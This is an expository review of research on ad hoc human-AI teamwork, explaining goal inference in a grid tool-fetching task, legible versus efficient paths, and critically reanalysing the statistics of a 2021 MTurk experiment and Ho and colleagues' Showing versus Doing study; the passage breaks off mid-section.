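# How people behave when an AI teammate must work out their goal from their actions

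## The problem: helping someone whose goal you have to guess

Ad hoc teamwork means working with teammates one has not met, without agreeing on plans or conventions beforehand. People do it all the time, for example in pick-up soccer games. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) set it as a challenge for artificial intelligence in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, which opens with a human example. A cyclist falls in a park abroad, and several strangers with no common language run to help. One of them has to phone for an ambulance and another has to check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or who has trained in first aid.

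In Stone and colleagues' test for a good team player, an evaluator starts with a team that can do the task, replaces one random member with the candidate agent and records the score. The evaluator repeats this over many tasks and teams, does the same for a rival candidate, and compares the totals. The test measures how well the agent does with whatever teammates it gets, and the agent is not allowed to improve them. Stone and colleagues write that a teammate with less skill and knowledge than the agent simply "is what it is".

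*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) reduces the setting to two assumptions: all teammates want to cooperate, and the helper can change neither them nor the rules of their environment, so it has to plan around what they do. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the lack of prior coordination as a separate assumption and loosens the others slightly. Teammates may have private aims, as long as these do not conflict with the shared one. They may also learn during the task, but the helper cannot control how they learn and can influence them only through their reactions to its actions.

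A person may want to cooperate with an AI teammate without knowing how. They may want to finish the job quickly and not realize that the AI is trying to infer their goal from their movements. For a long time, the question of how people behave in this situation rarely came up because researchers mostly tested their agents alongside other programs, as *Reasoning about Human Behavior in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues, 2021) pointed out. Researchers have to observe how people move, since they can't specify it as they can for a program.

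### The tool-fetching task

Mirsky and colleagues were thinking of a hospital robot that brings a physician the right instrument without bothering them with questions. They simplified this into the tool-fetching task, which takes place on a grid with several workstations and a toolbox. One player, the worker, has a particular station as a goal and walks to it. The other player, the fetcher, must get the tool that fits that station from the toolbox and bring it there, without being told which station is the goal.

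Both players act simultaneously in each time step. Each can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put, and the fetcher can also use a step to pick up a tool. The fetcher can carry only one tool, so if it picks up another, it drops the old one on that square. The run ends when both players have reached the station and the fetcher holds the right tool.

In 2020 a program played the worker, and the fetcher could ask it questions. Suriadinata and colleagues gave the worker's role to people and took the questions away, which leaves the fetcher with nothing but the worker's steps to go on. It relies on online goal inference, meaning that it updates a probability for each possible goal after every action, while the task is still going on. The rule has four parts:

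1. For each station, check whether the worker's latest step lay on a shortest route to it. If not, multiply that station's probability by 0.05.
2. Divide all the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
3. Set aside every station whose probability is now below 0.05. If only one is left, treat it as the goal.
4. If several are left, take an action that is optimal for all of them. If there is no such action, wait.

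A small grid illustrates the rule. The worker starts at (0,0). Station A is at (3,3), three squares right and three up, and station B is at (3,0), three squares right. The worker's goal is A, and the fetcher starts by assigning each station a probability of 0.50.

The worker could go up three times and then right three times, or right three times and then up three times. Both routes reach A in six steps, the fewest possible. But the first step up leads away from B, so B's probability drops to 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025. Dividing by the new sum, 0.525, gives 0.048, which is below the threshold, so the fetcher sets B aside after one step. If the worker goes right first, the three steps fit A and B equally well, and the probabilities don't change. B doesn't fall to 0.048 until step 4, when the worker passes it by and heads up.

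The table shows both routes, with a toolbox three steps from the fetcher. The players move at the same time, so the fetcher's action in any row can depend only on the rows above it.

| Step | Up first: probability of B after the step | Up first: fetcher's action | Right first: probability of B after the step | Right first: fetcher's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | walks to toolbox | 0.50 | walks to toolbox |
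| 2 | 0.002 | walks to toolbox | 0.50 | walks to toolbox |
| 3 | 0.0001 | reaches toolbox | 0.50 | reaches toolbox |
| 4 | 0.0001 | takes A's tool | 0.048 | waits |
| 5 | 0.0001 | carries it to A | 0.002 | takes A's tool |
| 6 | 0.0001 | carries it to A | 0.0001 | carries it to A |

### When an unclear path costs time

Not knowing the goal doesn't delay the fetcher for the first three steps, because it has to walk to the toolbox anyway. When it arrives, it already knows which tool to choose if the worker went up first, but it has to wait one step if the worker went right first. If the toolbox were five steps away, the fetcher wouldn't have to wait in either case, because the worker would head up at step 4, while the fetcher was still walking. In general, if the worker's path makes the goal clear at step T and the toolbox is k steps from the fetcher, the fetcher waits T − k steps, or not at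 all if T ≤ k.

In Mirsky and colleagues' more general form of the condition, ambiguity does harm only while the worker's goal is still unclear and the fetcher's next move depends on it. In their example, the worker can take nine steps without showing which of two stations is the goal, and the fetcher has to commit from step six, so the ambiguity matters only from step six to step nine. A third station on the same grid never causes trouble, because the worker's steps always distinguish it from the others before the fetcher reaches the toolbox. Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, made the task harder by spreading the tools over several toolboxes, so the fetcher may need to know something about the goal before it can decide which way to walk.

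For a wait to hurt the team, it must also lengthen the run, which happens only if the fetcher is the last to arrive. The worker needs six steps to reach A. If the toolbox is three steps from the fetcher and three from A, the fetcher needs seven steps, including one for the pickup, and waiting one step makes it eight. If the toolbox were right beside A, the fetcher would need only five, so it could wait a step and still arrive with the worker. In at least some of the layouts that Suriadinata and colleagues used, a wait would lengthen the run, since the worker's shortest route ran from two to seven steps, while the shortest plan for the two players together ran from five to eleven.

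A worker who gives the matter no thought might choose at random among the twenty shortest routes from (0,0) to A. Ten of these begin with a step up, which rules out B at once. Six rule it out at step 2, three at step 3, and only one, which starts with three steps right, at step 4. On average, the worker would reveal the goal after 1.75 steps, a quantity that Macke and colleagues call the expected divergence point. The fetcher would have to wait one time in twenty if the toolbox is three steps away, but half the time if it is one step away, so how much carelessness delays the fetcher depends heavily on the layout.

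### Efficient paths and clear paths

An optimal path takes the fewest possible steps from the worker's start to their goal. A legible path lets an observer tell the true goal from the alternatives as early as possible.

The idea of legible movement comes from robotics. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) considers a person watching a robot, whereas in the tool-fetching task a machine watches a person. In a longer treatment, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) define legible motion as motion that lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal". Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal. When a robot's hand reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects, it moves predictably, but for much of the way nobody can tell which object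 it will grasp. If the hand swings wide of the wrong object, the target is clear early on, but the path is longer. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting, which people take more trouble over when somebody else has to read it. In their user studies, however, very exaggerated motion confused people and lowered their confidence about what the robot was doing.

A route can be both optimal and legible. If the goal is A, this is true of every shortest route that begins with a step up. The route that begins with three steps right is optimal but not legible. Suriadinata and colleagues count how many steps later than necessary a route makes the goal clear. Going up first scores zero, and going right three times first scores three. In fourteen of their sixteen layouts, some path was both shortest and clearest, but people often didn't take it.

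The properties can also conflict. Suppose the goal is B. The only shortest route is three steps to the right, and each step suits A just as well, so the fetcher can identify the goal only when the worker stops. A worker who wanted to be clear might start with a step down, away from A, which adds two steps to the route. A human onlooker might well infer that the goal is B, but the fetcher would not. A step down leads away from both stations, so the rule shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, and the division in part 2 restores them to 0.50 each.

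The same thing happens in the 2021 experiment's two remaining layouts, where the stations are clustered. Suriadinata and colleagues explain that a step north in these layouts could hint at the northernmost station while making the route longer than necessary. But if that step leads away from the northernmost station, it also leads away from all the others, so their fetcher's probabilities would not change. A helper that counts only efficient steps as evidence will miss the hint in a deliberate detour, so whether a path is legible depends on the observer as much as on the path.

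Clarity and efficiency usually seem to conflict outside grids and robot arms. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generated plans for several standard planning problems and found that clearer plans were generally less efficient, although some kinds of problem allowed more clarity than others.

### Workers who take wrong steps

The worker in these examples never makes a mistake. Suppose one station is to the worker's left and another, the goal, is to the right. If the worker steps right, the fetcher identifies the goal immediately. But after a mistaken step left, the probability that the right-hand station is the goal falls from 0.50 to 0.048, and the fetcher rules it out. If the fetcher is at the toolbox then, it picks up the wrong tool.

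One step back to the right only returns the fetcher to 0.50 for each station, because it counts against the left-hand station exactly as much as the slip counted against the right-hand one. A second step right lowers the probability of the left-hand station to 0.048. One wrong step therefore takes two steps to correct, and the goal becomes clear at step 3 instead of step 1.

Multiplying a station's probability by 0.05 never rules it out, so the worker's goal still becomes clear after the slip. Macke and colleagues used a stricter rule that sets a station's probability to zero after one non-optimal step. Under that rule, the slip would rule out the true goal for good, and the step back would rule out the other station too, leaving the fetcher with no candidates. This could not happen in their simulations, because the worker was a program that always took a shortest path.

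How soon the fetcher acts on its estimate is a separate choice. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) kept the factor of 0.05 but had its fetcher commit to a station only once that station's probability passed 0.95. With two stations this makes no difference, because a single step that favours one station over the other raises its probability to 0.952. With one station on the right and three on the left, a step right raises the right-hand station to only 0.87. The 2021 fetcher would already treat that station as the goal, because the other three are at 0.043 each. Under the 2025 threshold, the fetcher waits for a second step right, which raises the probability to 0.99. The stricter threshold gives some protection against the worker's slips, but the fetcher starts later when the first step was intentional.

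Behind any such setting is a guess about how often people slip. The usual way to make the guess explicit is a noisy-rational model, a model of a person who picks better actions more often, but not always. It also goes by the names Boltzmann, softmax and quantal response. Hanina, Mirsky and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Human Rationality in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, apply it to the tool-fetching task. The probability that a person takes action a is

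P(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ exp(λ · u(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the person, and u measures how good an action is. The number λ is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At zero the person chooses at random. As λ grows, the choice approaches the best action every time. Dragan and Srinivasa build their model of the observer on the same exponential form, with costlier movements exponentially less probable.

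Suppose the worker is again at (0,0), with A as the goal and open squares in all four directions. We define u as minus the number of steps left after the move, and we ignore the option of staying put. Moving up or right leaves five steps, so u = −5, while moving left or down leaves seven, so u = −7. With λ = 1, the worker goes up with probability 0.44, right with 0.44, and left or down with 0.06 each, so about one step in eight is wrong. With λ = 2, fewer than one in fifty is wrong, and with λ = 0, half are. The share of errors also depends on the layout. If the goal is B, only a step right brings the worker closer, and with λ = 1 the worker takes it with probability 0.71. The error rate is then 29%, even though λ is the same.

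A fetcher that used this model would draw different conclusions in the worked example. On the ambiguous route, it first sees a step right, which a worker bound for B takes with probability 0.71 and a worker bound for A with probability 0.44. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and after three steps right it reaches 0.81, although the goal is A. These steps therefore mislead a noisy-rational observer, whereas under the 2021 rule they are uninformative. The clear route also reveals the goal more slowly. With λ = 1, a first step up lowers the probability of B to 0.18 rather than 0.048, because the step might have been a slip. A larger λ would make the fetcher quicker to decide but easier to fool, and finding the value that suits people requires data on how they walk.

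## The 2021 experiment: efficient paths, but seldom the clearest ones

Suriadinata and colleagues collected such data from 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do short tasks for small payments. They presented the results at a workshop in May 2021 as part of a work in progress.

Each participant received $0.50 and played the worker once in each of sixteen layouts, in random order. The fetcher was the program described above. A title above the grid named the goal station, which had a brighter colour than the others. The layouts fall into seven types.

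| Where the stations lie | Number of layouts | Steps on a shortest route | Earliest step at which the goal can be clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the left and right of the worker | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Split horizontally | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Split vertically | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| At the corners of a diamond | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| At the corners of a square | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Clustered | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Clustered | 1 | 7 | 7 |

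Nearly all the published numbers come from the first fourteen layouts, where being clear takes no extra steps. That gives 45 × 14 = 630 runs, or 210 per condition.

### Three sets of instructions

All participants first read a general description of the grid and the two players. The fifteen people in the Baseline condition then read only about their own job, which was to move to the goal station and press a "Done" button there. They had to check the goal each time because it changed from layout to layout. Nobody told them that the fetcher was trying to work out where they were heading.

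The fifteen people in the Incentive condition read the same text with two additions in bold. One explained that the fetcher did not know the goal and would have to infer it from the worker's actions before choosing the matching tool at the toolbox. The other offered a bonus of another $0.50 to the top 10% of participants, ranked by number of steps, not time.

The last fifteen participants, in the Instruction condition, read all of this too. They were also told that their main objective should be to let the fetcher "figure out where your goal is in the least amount of moves", so that it could identify as soon as possible which tool to bring.

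In their workshop slides, *Human Behavior in Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Suriadinata, Macke and colleagues (2021) explain the conditions with a hospital example. In Baseline, someone tells you to go to Room R. In Incentive, you also hear that Nurse N will get your tools and that good performance earns a reward. In Instruction, you must also let Nurse N know, without talking, where you are going. The example slightly understates what the Incentive group knew, because they had read that the fetcher needed to guess.

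Suriadinata and colleagues made two predictions for each condition. They expected Baseline participants to miss the shortest path, and to pass up a clear path even when it wasn't longer than the one they took. They expected the other two groups to take shortest paths, and to prefer a clear path if it was also a shortest one.

### Most runs took a shortest path

To measure efficiency, Suriadinata and colleagues counted how many steps each worker took beyond the minimum and averaged this excess for each layout. They used a one-tailed paired t-test to compare these averages with those of a hypothetical perfect worker, whose excess is always zero. The difference was significant in all three conditions, with p = 0.034 for Baseline, below 0.001 for Incentive and 0.003 for Instruction (given as 0.002 in a later passage). They conclude in their introduction that people "usually do not act in an optimal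 way".

Of the 630 runs, 389 were optimal but not legible, 151 were both, 11 were legible but not optimal, and 79 were neither. So 540 runs, or 86%, followed a shortest path. The paper concludes that many users missed the shortest path "in most instances", which is hard to square with a failure rate of one run in seven. Perhaps it means that in most layouts at least one person took a longer path, which raised the average above the minimum. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim.

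The t-test could not show how many extra steps people took. Nobody can take fewer steps than the minimum, so the average excess is zero only if every participant walks perfectly, and one wasted step by one person makes the hypothesis of perfect walking false. It takes only slightly more than that for the t-test to reach significance. If eleven of the fourteen layouts had no excess and the other three had the same average excess, then t = 1.88 and p is about 0.04. These values are the same whether the excess in those three layouts was a tenth of a step or ten steps, because the size cancels out of the formula.

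The p-values therefore show that people in every group made some slips, and that the slips occurred in more than one or two layouts. Suriadinata and colleagues report the size of the excess only in a chart.

Participants took an inefficient path in 90 of the 630 runs, or one in seven. In each of them, a fetcher that followed Macke and colleagues' strict rule would have permanently eliminated the true goal. The softer rule was therefore the right choice, even for people who mostly walk efficiently.

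### How often the goal was clear

By the published counts, 162 of the 630 runs (26%) revealed the goal at the earliest possible step, which gave them a clarity score of zero. Of the 540 efficient runs, 151 (28%) were also as clear as possible. People usually reached the station efficiently but seldom revealed their goal as early as they could have, although they could have done so without losing efficiency.

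A score above zero does not always mean a bad signal, though. In the four layouts with stations at the corners of a square, a shortest route consists of two steps in one direction and two in another, in any order. Four of the six possible routes reveal the goal at the second step. The other two, which go straight until they have to turn, reveal it at the third, so an efficient worker is never more than one step late. The 26% figure does not distinguish this one-step delay from a much longer one.

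The same arithmetic raises a question about the 26%. If workers ignored the fetcher and chose at random among the six routes, two thirds of the runs in the square layouts would score zero. In other layouts, an efficient worker is almost always clear. When one station is to the left and one to the right, the only shortest route heads straight for the goal, and its first step rules out the other station. The diamond should work the same way, because all four of its corners are four steps from the worker. On a grid, that puts the worker in the centre, with each station straight ahead in one of the four directions.

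That makes six layouts, or 270 runs, in which every efficient run is automatically clear. Only 90 runs in the whole data set were inefficient. Even if all 90 were in these six layouts, the other 180 runs would be both efficient and clear, but the published figure is 151.

So either this reading of the layouts is wrong or the counts are. Suriadinata and colleagues may simply have swapped two numbers, in which case 389 runs were both efficient and clear and 151 were only efficient. That would make 400 runs, or 63%, as clear as they could be. Some of their sentences fit the swapped counts better. They write that "most workers will act legibly as soon as possible", and that the majority acted both optimally and legibly, but 26% is not a majority. Other statements fit the counts as printed. In the same paragraph they write that even more people took an optimal path that was not necessarily legible,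 and in the introduction they list people's failure to choose the clearest path as a main finding.

The layouts are also uncertain. Suriadinata and colleagues give grid sizes from 5×3 to 15×9, while Hanina and colleagues, who later used the same runs to fit a rationality score, give 3×5 to 6×10. A diamond that reaches four squares in every direction fits on the 15×9 grid but not on any grid in the range Hanina and colleagues give.

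The 86% is unaffected because it is the sum of the two numbers that may have been swapped. The 26% is the figure as published and should be quoted with that caution. On either reading, people passed up a free chance to be clearer in a large share of runs, between 37% and 74%.

### What the request to be clear changed

Suriadinata and colleagues sorted the runs into those that scored zero and those that scored more, then compared the groups' proportions with a chi-square test, a test of whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. Baseline differed detectably from Instruction (p = 0.01) but not from Incentive (p = 0.92).

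The paper does not report the proportion of clear runs in each group, but the p-values and the total of 162 clear runs nearly determine it. If the tests counted runs, a p-value of 0.92 means that Baseline and Incentive differed by only a run or two out of 210. The other comparison gives p = 0.01 only if Baseline and Incentive each had about 46 clear runs and Instruction about 70. The explicit request therefore raised the share of clear runs from roughly 22% to 33%, or from about 60% to 71% if the two counts did change places. The gap is 11 or 12 percentage points either way.

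That effect is useful for one extra passage of bold text, but modest given that the passage told people to make clarity their main objective. The talk's slides summarize the result as "humans are legible given explicit instructions", but according to the printed counts, two thirds of the runs in the Instruction condition still revealed the goal later than necessary.

The p = 0.01 result may overstate the evidence, because the 210 runs in each condition came from fifteen people. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) warns against inflating the units of analysis, which means counting many observations from the same person as if each came from a different one. Someone who habitually walks straight until forced to turn will do so in layout after layout, so fourteen runs by that person provide less evidence than one run each by fourteen people.

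A common correction divides the chi-square statistic by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per person, here 14, and ρ measures how alike one person's runs are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.05, the divisor is 1.65 and the p-value rises from 0.01 to about 0.045. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.09. A fairly mild tendency towards personal habits would therefore make the result non-significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Averaging each person's runs first and comparing the two groups of fifteen averages would have avoided the problem, though with groups that small, a difference must exceed about one standard deviation for a t-test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

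The result for the Incentive group is uncertain for a different reason. Suriadinata and colleagues found no significant effect of incentives, although their introduction says that incentives made people "act more legibly than without these aids". The explanation and the bonus may still have helped, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that there are too few data to detect one, as Makin and Orban de Xivry point out. With 210 runs per group, the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points each way. Allowing for personal habits with ρ = 0.1, it is about twelve, as large as the whole effect of the explicit request.

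Suriadinata and colleagues also do not compare Incentive directly with Instruction, the only two conditions that differ in a single respect. This omission probably does little harm here, although it is usually serious. Makin and Orban de Xivry list it among their ten mistakes, since one significant and one non-significant result do not establish a significant difference between the two. Baseline and Incentive had almost the same number of clear runs, so a direct test of Incentive against Instruction would also have given a p-value close to 0.01, with the same weakness about repeated runs. The explicit request is therefore the most likely cause. No group received the request alone, so it is unknown whether it would have worked without the explanation and the bonus.

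### Six predictions and their verdicts

The table sets the six predictions beside the evidence and the verdict that Suriadinata and colleagues reached.

| Condition | Prediction | Evidence they cite | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Will not take a shortest path | p = 0.034 against a perfect worker | Supported |
| Baseline | Will not choose a clear path | Most participants clear in every condition | Refuted in the analysis, supported in the conclusion |
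| Incentive | Will take a shortest path | p < 0.001 against a perfect worker | Refuted |
| Incentive | Will prefer a clear path | p = 0.92 against Baseline | Refuted |
| Instruction | Will take a shortest path | p = 0.003 against a perfect worker | Refuted |
| Instruction | Will prefer a clear path | p = 0.01 against Baseline | Supported |

The results on path length depend on the choice of test. The prediction that people will take the shortest path fails if slips are common enough to detect, and the opposite prediction then succeeds on the same evidence. A test of whether most runs were efficient would have given a positive result, since 86% were efficient overall.

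Suriadinata and colleagues contradict themselves on whether people act clearly. In their analysis, they reject the prediction that Baseline participants will be unclear, because most people acted legibly under all conditions. But in their conclusion, they write that their data support the hypothesis that people will not be clear unless explicitly told to be.

The verdict on the Incentive group is also inconsistent with the statement that most people acted legibly under all conditions. If that statement is right, the prediction that people in the Incentive condition would prefer a clear path should stand. Suriadinata and colleagues reject it because the group was no clearer than Baseline, but the prediction did not compare the two groups. The printed counts support only the Baseline prediction, and the statement supports only the Incentive prediction. They reject both, which is consistent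 with the statement for Baseline and with the counts for Incentive.

### Did asking for clarity make people less efficient?

Suriadinata and colleagues also report that participants "acted less optimally when given legibility instructions", even though the layouts had a path that was both shortest and clearest. If this is right, a designer who asks people to signal their goals gets clearer movements but also more wrong ones, and the helper has to handle both.

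The evidence is a chart of how often people were efficient and how often they were clear in each condition. In the abstract, Suriadinata and colleagues write that optimality and legibility both differ significantly between conditions, but the only path-length tests they report compare each group with the perfect worker, not with the other groups. The three p-values from those tests can't be used to rank the groups, because a p-value depends on how consistent the excess path length is across layouts as well as on its size. For example, the Incentive group has the smallest p-value, but that doesn't show that its paths were the least efficient.

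For Instruction to differ from Baseline at the 0.05 level, the 90 inefficient runs would have had to split something like 25 in Baseline, 25 in Incentive and 40 in Instruction, even without correcting for repeated runs by the same people. The real split may have been this uneven, but the paper doesn't report it. Hanina and colleagues later repeated the claim that optimality generally decreased under more elaborate instructions, but they pooled the three conditions in their own analysis, so their paper adds no evidence for it.

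If the decrease is real, it could come from people who made mistakes while trying to think about two things at once, or from people who exaggerated on purpose, for example by swinging wide of one station to show that they wanted another. Exaggeration seems less likely because only 11 runs were clear but inefficient. But the measure of clarity follows the fetcher's rule, which gives no credit for a step away from every station. A run with such a detour, even one meant as a signal, would have ended up among the 79 that were neither efficient nor clear, along with runs in which people pressed the wrong key. Suriadinata and colleagues describe some of these participants as exploratory. They recorded every action, so a closer look at the paths might have separated deliberate signals from mistakes.

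The finding is best treated as a hypothesis. It is plausible, it matters for design, and the experiment doesn't test it.

### When clarity costs steps

The two clustered layouts were included to show what people do when a clearer path might be longer. The 45 participants' 90 runs in these layouts are not among the 630.

Suriadinata and colleagues report that they "noticed" people taking the shortest path even when it wasn't the most legible one, and they suggest that people put efficiency before clarity. They give no counts and no breakdown by condition, which a reader would need to judge that suggestion. Baseline participants did not know that anybody was watching for a signal, so their short paths are not evidence that they put efficiency first. The Incentive group knew, but had a bonus for taking few steps. Only the Instruction group had a reason to weigh efficiency against clarity. If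 its fifteen members also kept to the shortest path after reading that clarity was their main objective, that would be good evidence that people are reluctant to take extra steps to be clear. It could equally mean that they didn't see how a detour would help, since each of them saw each clustered layout only once, among fourteen others in which no detour was needed.

### Who was reading the instructions

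The three conditions differed only in what was on the instruction page, so a participant who skimmed it was effectively in the Baseline condition. Skimming is a concern on MTurk, but Suriadinata and colleagues describe no comprehension questions, attention checks or restrictions on who could take part.

Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, tested MTurk participants not long after the tool-fetching experiment. One group met the conventional entry requirements of at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. They read two short articles and answered three questions on each, averaging 4.6 correct answers out of six and so missing nearly a quarter. A group vetted by the company CloudResearch averaged 5.3. Several members of the research team work for CloudResearch, so they had an interest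 in the comparison, but the conventional group's score is informative by itself.

More recent figures are worse. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave more than 1,300 participants questionnaires that included trivial checks, such as subtracting 12 from 17. People recruited without restrictions failed many of the checks, as did those with an approval rate of at least 95%. Only workers whom MTurk certifies as top performers passed almost all of them. Shimoni and Axelrod collected their data in 2024 and stress that quality on the platform keeps changing, so their results can't be assumed to hold for 2021.

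Careless reading would have made the three groups behave more alike, which is another possible explanation for the p-value of 0.92. The explicit request may therefore have had a larger effect on the participants who read it. Carelessness may also account for some of the 90 inefficient runs, and if so, better-screened participants would walk even more efficiently.

Most participants, however, were clearly paying attention to the grid, since 86% of runs followed a shortest path. Someone who chose at random among the four directions and staying put would find the shortest route in a two-step layout one time in 25, and less often in the longer ones. This doesn't show whether participants had paid attention to the page before the grid.

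### What the bonus rewarded

An unclear path matters only if it makes the team slower, and Suriadinata and colleagues don't report how long the team took. They give neither the fetcher's steps nor its waits, although they knew the length of the best joint plan for every layout and could have calculated how much longer each team took. One of their conclusions is that people do not always choose the legible plan that minimizes the total cost to the team, but the data they present are about when the goal became clear, not the total cost. In a square layout where the toolbox is three or more steps from the fetcher, even the least clear of the shortest routes would not have made the fetcher wait. In their later version of the task, Amitai and colleagues scored each run by the number of steps until the fetcher joined the worker. They also gave participants a tutorial and comprehension questions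 first.

The same gap affects the bonus. The offer was for the top 10% by the number of steps "the experiment takes", which participants could read in two ways. If it meant the steps until both players had arrived with the right tool, an unclear path could cost the worker money. If it meant the worker's own steps, clarity earned nothing, and the bonus rewarded what most people did anyway.

It isn't clear from the descriptions of the task which it was. The rule that both players must arrive before a run ends supports the first reading, but according to Hanina and colleagues, a run ended when the worker reached the goal and chose to work there. Participants were also told to press "Done" once they had arrived, with no instruction in the quoted text to wait for the fetcher.

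The prize was also small, worth an expected five cents to a participant with an average chance of being in the top 10%. The Incentive condition combined this prize with an explanation of the fetcher's problem, and the prize may have gone to participants who took the shortest path and ignored the fetcher. The condition therefore doesn't show how people behave when they have good reason to make themselves understood.

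## What changes when people are asked, and paid, to show their goal

Five years before the tool-fetching experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) had given people such a reason in *Showing versus Doing*. They studied how doing a task differs from showing someone how to do it. For example, a cook working alone prepares a chicken in whatever way is quick and safe. With a beginner watching, the same cook might make a point of washing their hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat, so that the beginner learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

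### The side from which people entered the goal

Ho and colleagues had 60 people on MTurk move around a small grid with three possible goals, labelled %, & and #. One person's data went missing, leaving 59. After a practice round in which everyone had to find the reward without help, the participants were split into two groups. The Do group read where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how many correct goals they reached. The Show group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", and their bonus depended on how well a randomly matched partner did. The partner would see the participant's moves but did not know where the reward was.

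The Show group could have walked exactly like the Do group, since any path that ends on the goal eventually reveals it, but some paths reveal it sooner. Someone who wants to reach & can go right and then up, but this looks at first like a walk to #, in the lower right corner. Going up first and then right avoids the confusion. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at which side people entered the goal from. They counted entering from the left as showing on the three rounds where the goal was &, and entering from above as showing on the three rounds where it was %.

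The Show group entered from the telling side in an average of 1.82 rounds out of three (61%), compared with 1.05 (35%) for the Do group (F(1,57) = 16.17, p < 0.001). This 26-point gap is more than twice the 11 or 12 points that the explicit request produced in the tool-fetching experiment, although the two measures are not the same. The evidence is also firmer, because the test's 57 degrees of freedom come from the number of people rather than the number of rounds. But people whose pay depended on being understood still chose the less telling side in about two rounds out of five.

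The model that Ho and colleagues were testing predicted no difference for #, but they noticed that more of the Show group seemed to swerve on the way there. People in the Show group changed direction more than once in an average of 0.83 rounds, compared with 0.26 in the Do group (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading directly for the goal. Since they chose this test after seeing the pattern, the p-value is weak evidence, and the explanation is a guess. It is worth following up because signals that the helper's model doesn't include may confuse the helper.

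### A model of showing in three steps

Ho and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which the person showing a task anticipates what an observer will infer.

The first step describes a person who is only doing the task. This is the noisy-rational model again. (Ho and colleagues use the reciprocal of λ, so that zero means perfect choice. Here λ keeps its earlier sense.) The probability of a whole path j, given a goal g, is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

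P_do(j | g) = P(first step | g) × P(second step | g) × …

The second step describes an observer who assumes that the person is only doing the task and works back to the goal with Bayes' rule:

P_observe(g | j) = P_do(j | g) · P(g) / Σ P_do(j | g′) · P(g′),

where the sum runs over all the possible goals g′. The third step describes the person who is showing. They choose a path according to how strongly it would convince that observer of the true goal:

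P_show(j | g) = P_observe(g | j)^α / Σ P_observe(g | j′)^α,

where the sum runs over all the paths j′ they might take. The number α sets how consistently they pick the most convincing path. At zero they choose at random.

Ho and colleagues use a grid with two goals in a short proof, and a similar grid can serve as an example here. It is three squares wide and two high. The worker starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. The worker can reach X in two steps, either by moving left and then up or by moving up and then left.

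Suppose the goal is X, λ is 1, and a move's score is again minus the number of steps left after it. At the start, left and up each leave one step and right leaves three, so their probabilities are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. From the bottom left corner, the worker then steps up into X with probability 0.88. From the top middle square, two moves lead away from X instead of one, so the probability of stepping into X is 0.79. Multiplying gives 0.41 for left-then-up and 0.37 for up-then-left. For a worker who wants Y, the same paths have probabilities 0.03 and 0.05. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal after each path.

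| Path to X | Probability if the worker is doing X | Probability if the worker is doing Y | Observer's belief in X after one step | Observer's belief in X after both steps | Probability if the worker is showing X (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Up, then left | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.37 |

A worker who is only doing the task takes the two paths about 53% and 47% of the time, and a worker who is showing the goal takes them 63% and 37% of the time. Changing α affects the size of this preference but not its direction. With α = 1, the two paths are almost equally likely, and the worker walks to Y about one time in ten, which a sensible teacher would not do.

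The two columns for the observer's belief matter most for live help. An observer who sees the whole path ends up fairly sure of X either way, at 0.93 or 0.88. After one step, the observer is already at 0.88 if the worker went left, but still at 0.50 if the worker went up. The choice of path therefore helps an observer only a little if they watch to the end, as the partners in Ho and colleagues' experiment did, and much more if they have to act at once.

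The third formula also has no term for effort. It scores a path only by what it conveys, though Ho and colleagues set a maximum length and leave out paths that a person doing the task would almost never take. The model therefore predicts loops when a worker can repeat a revealing step by returning through steps that reveal little, because each repetition adds evidence and the formula doesn't penalize the added length.

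### Detours over safe tiles

In the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, people had more to convey than a location. The grid had white tiles, which were always safe, and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or made the person lose two points per visit, so there were eight possible combinations. Reaching the yellow goal tile earned ten points, and each point was worth two cents. Sixty people took part, and Ho and colleagues excluded two for missing data.

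Everyone knew which colours were safe. The Do group earned points for their own performance. The Show group did too, but they also knew that another person would learn from watching them and apply that knowledge to a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the Show participant's bonus.

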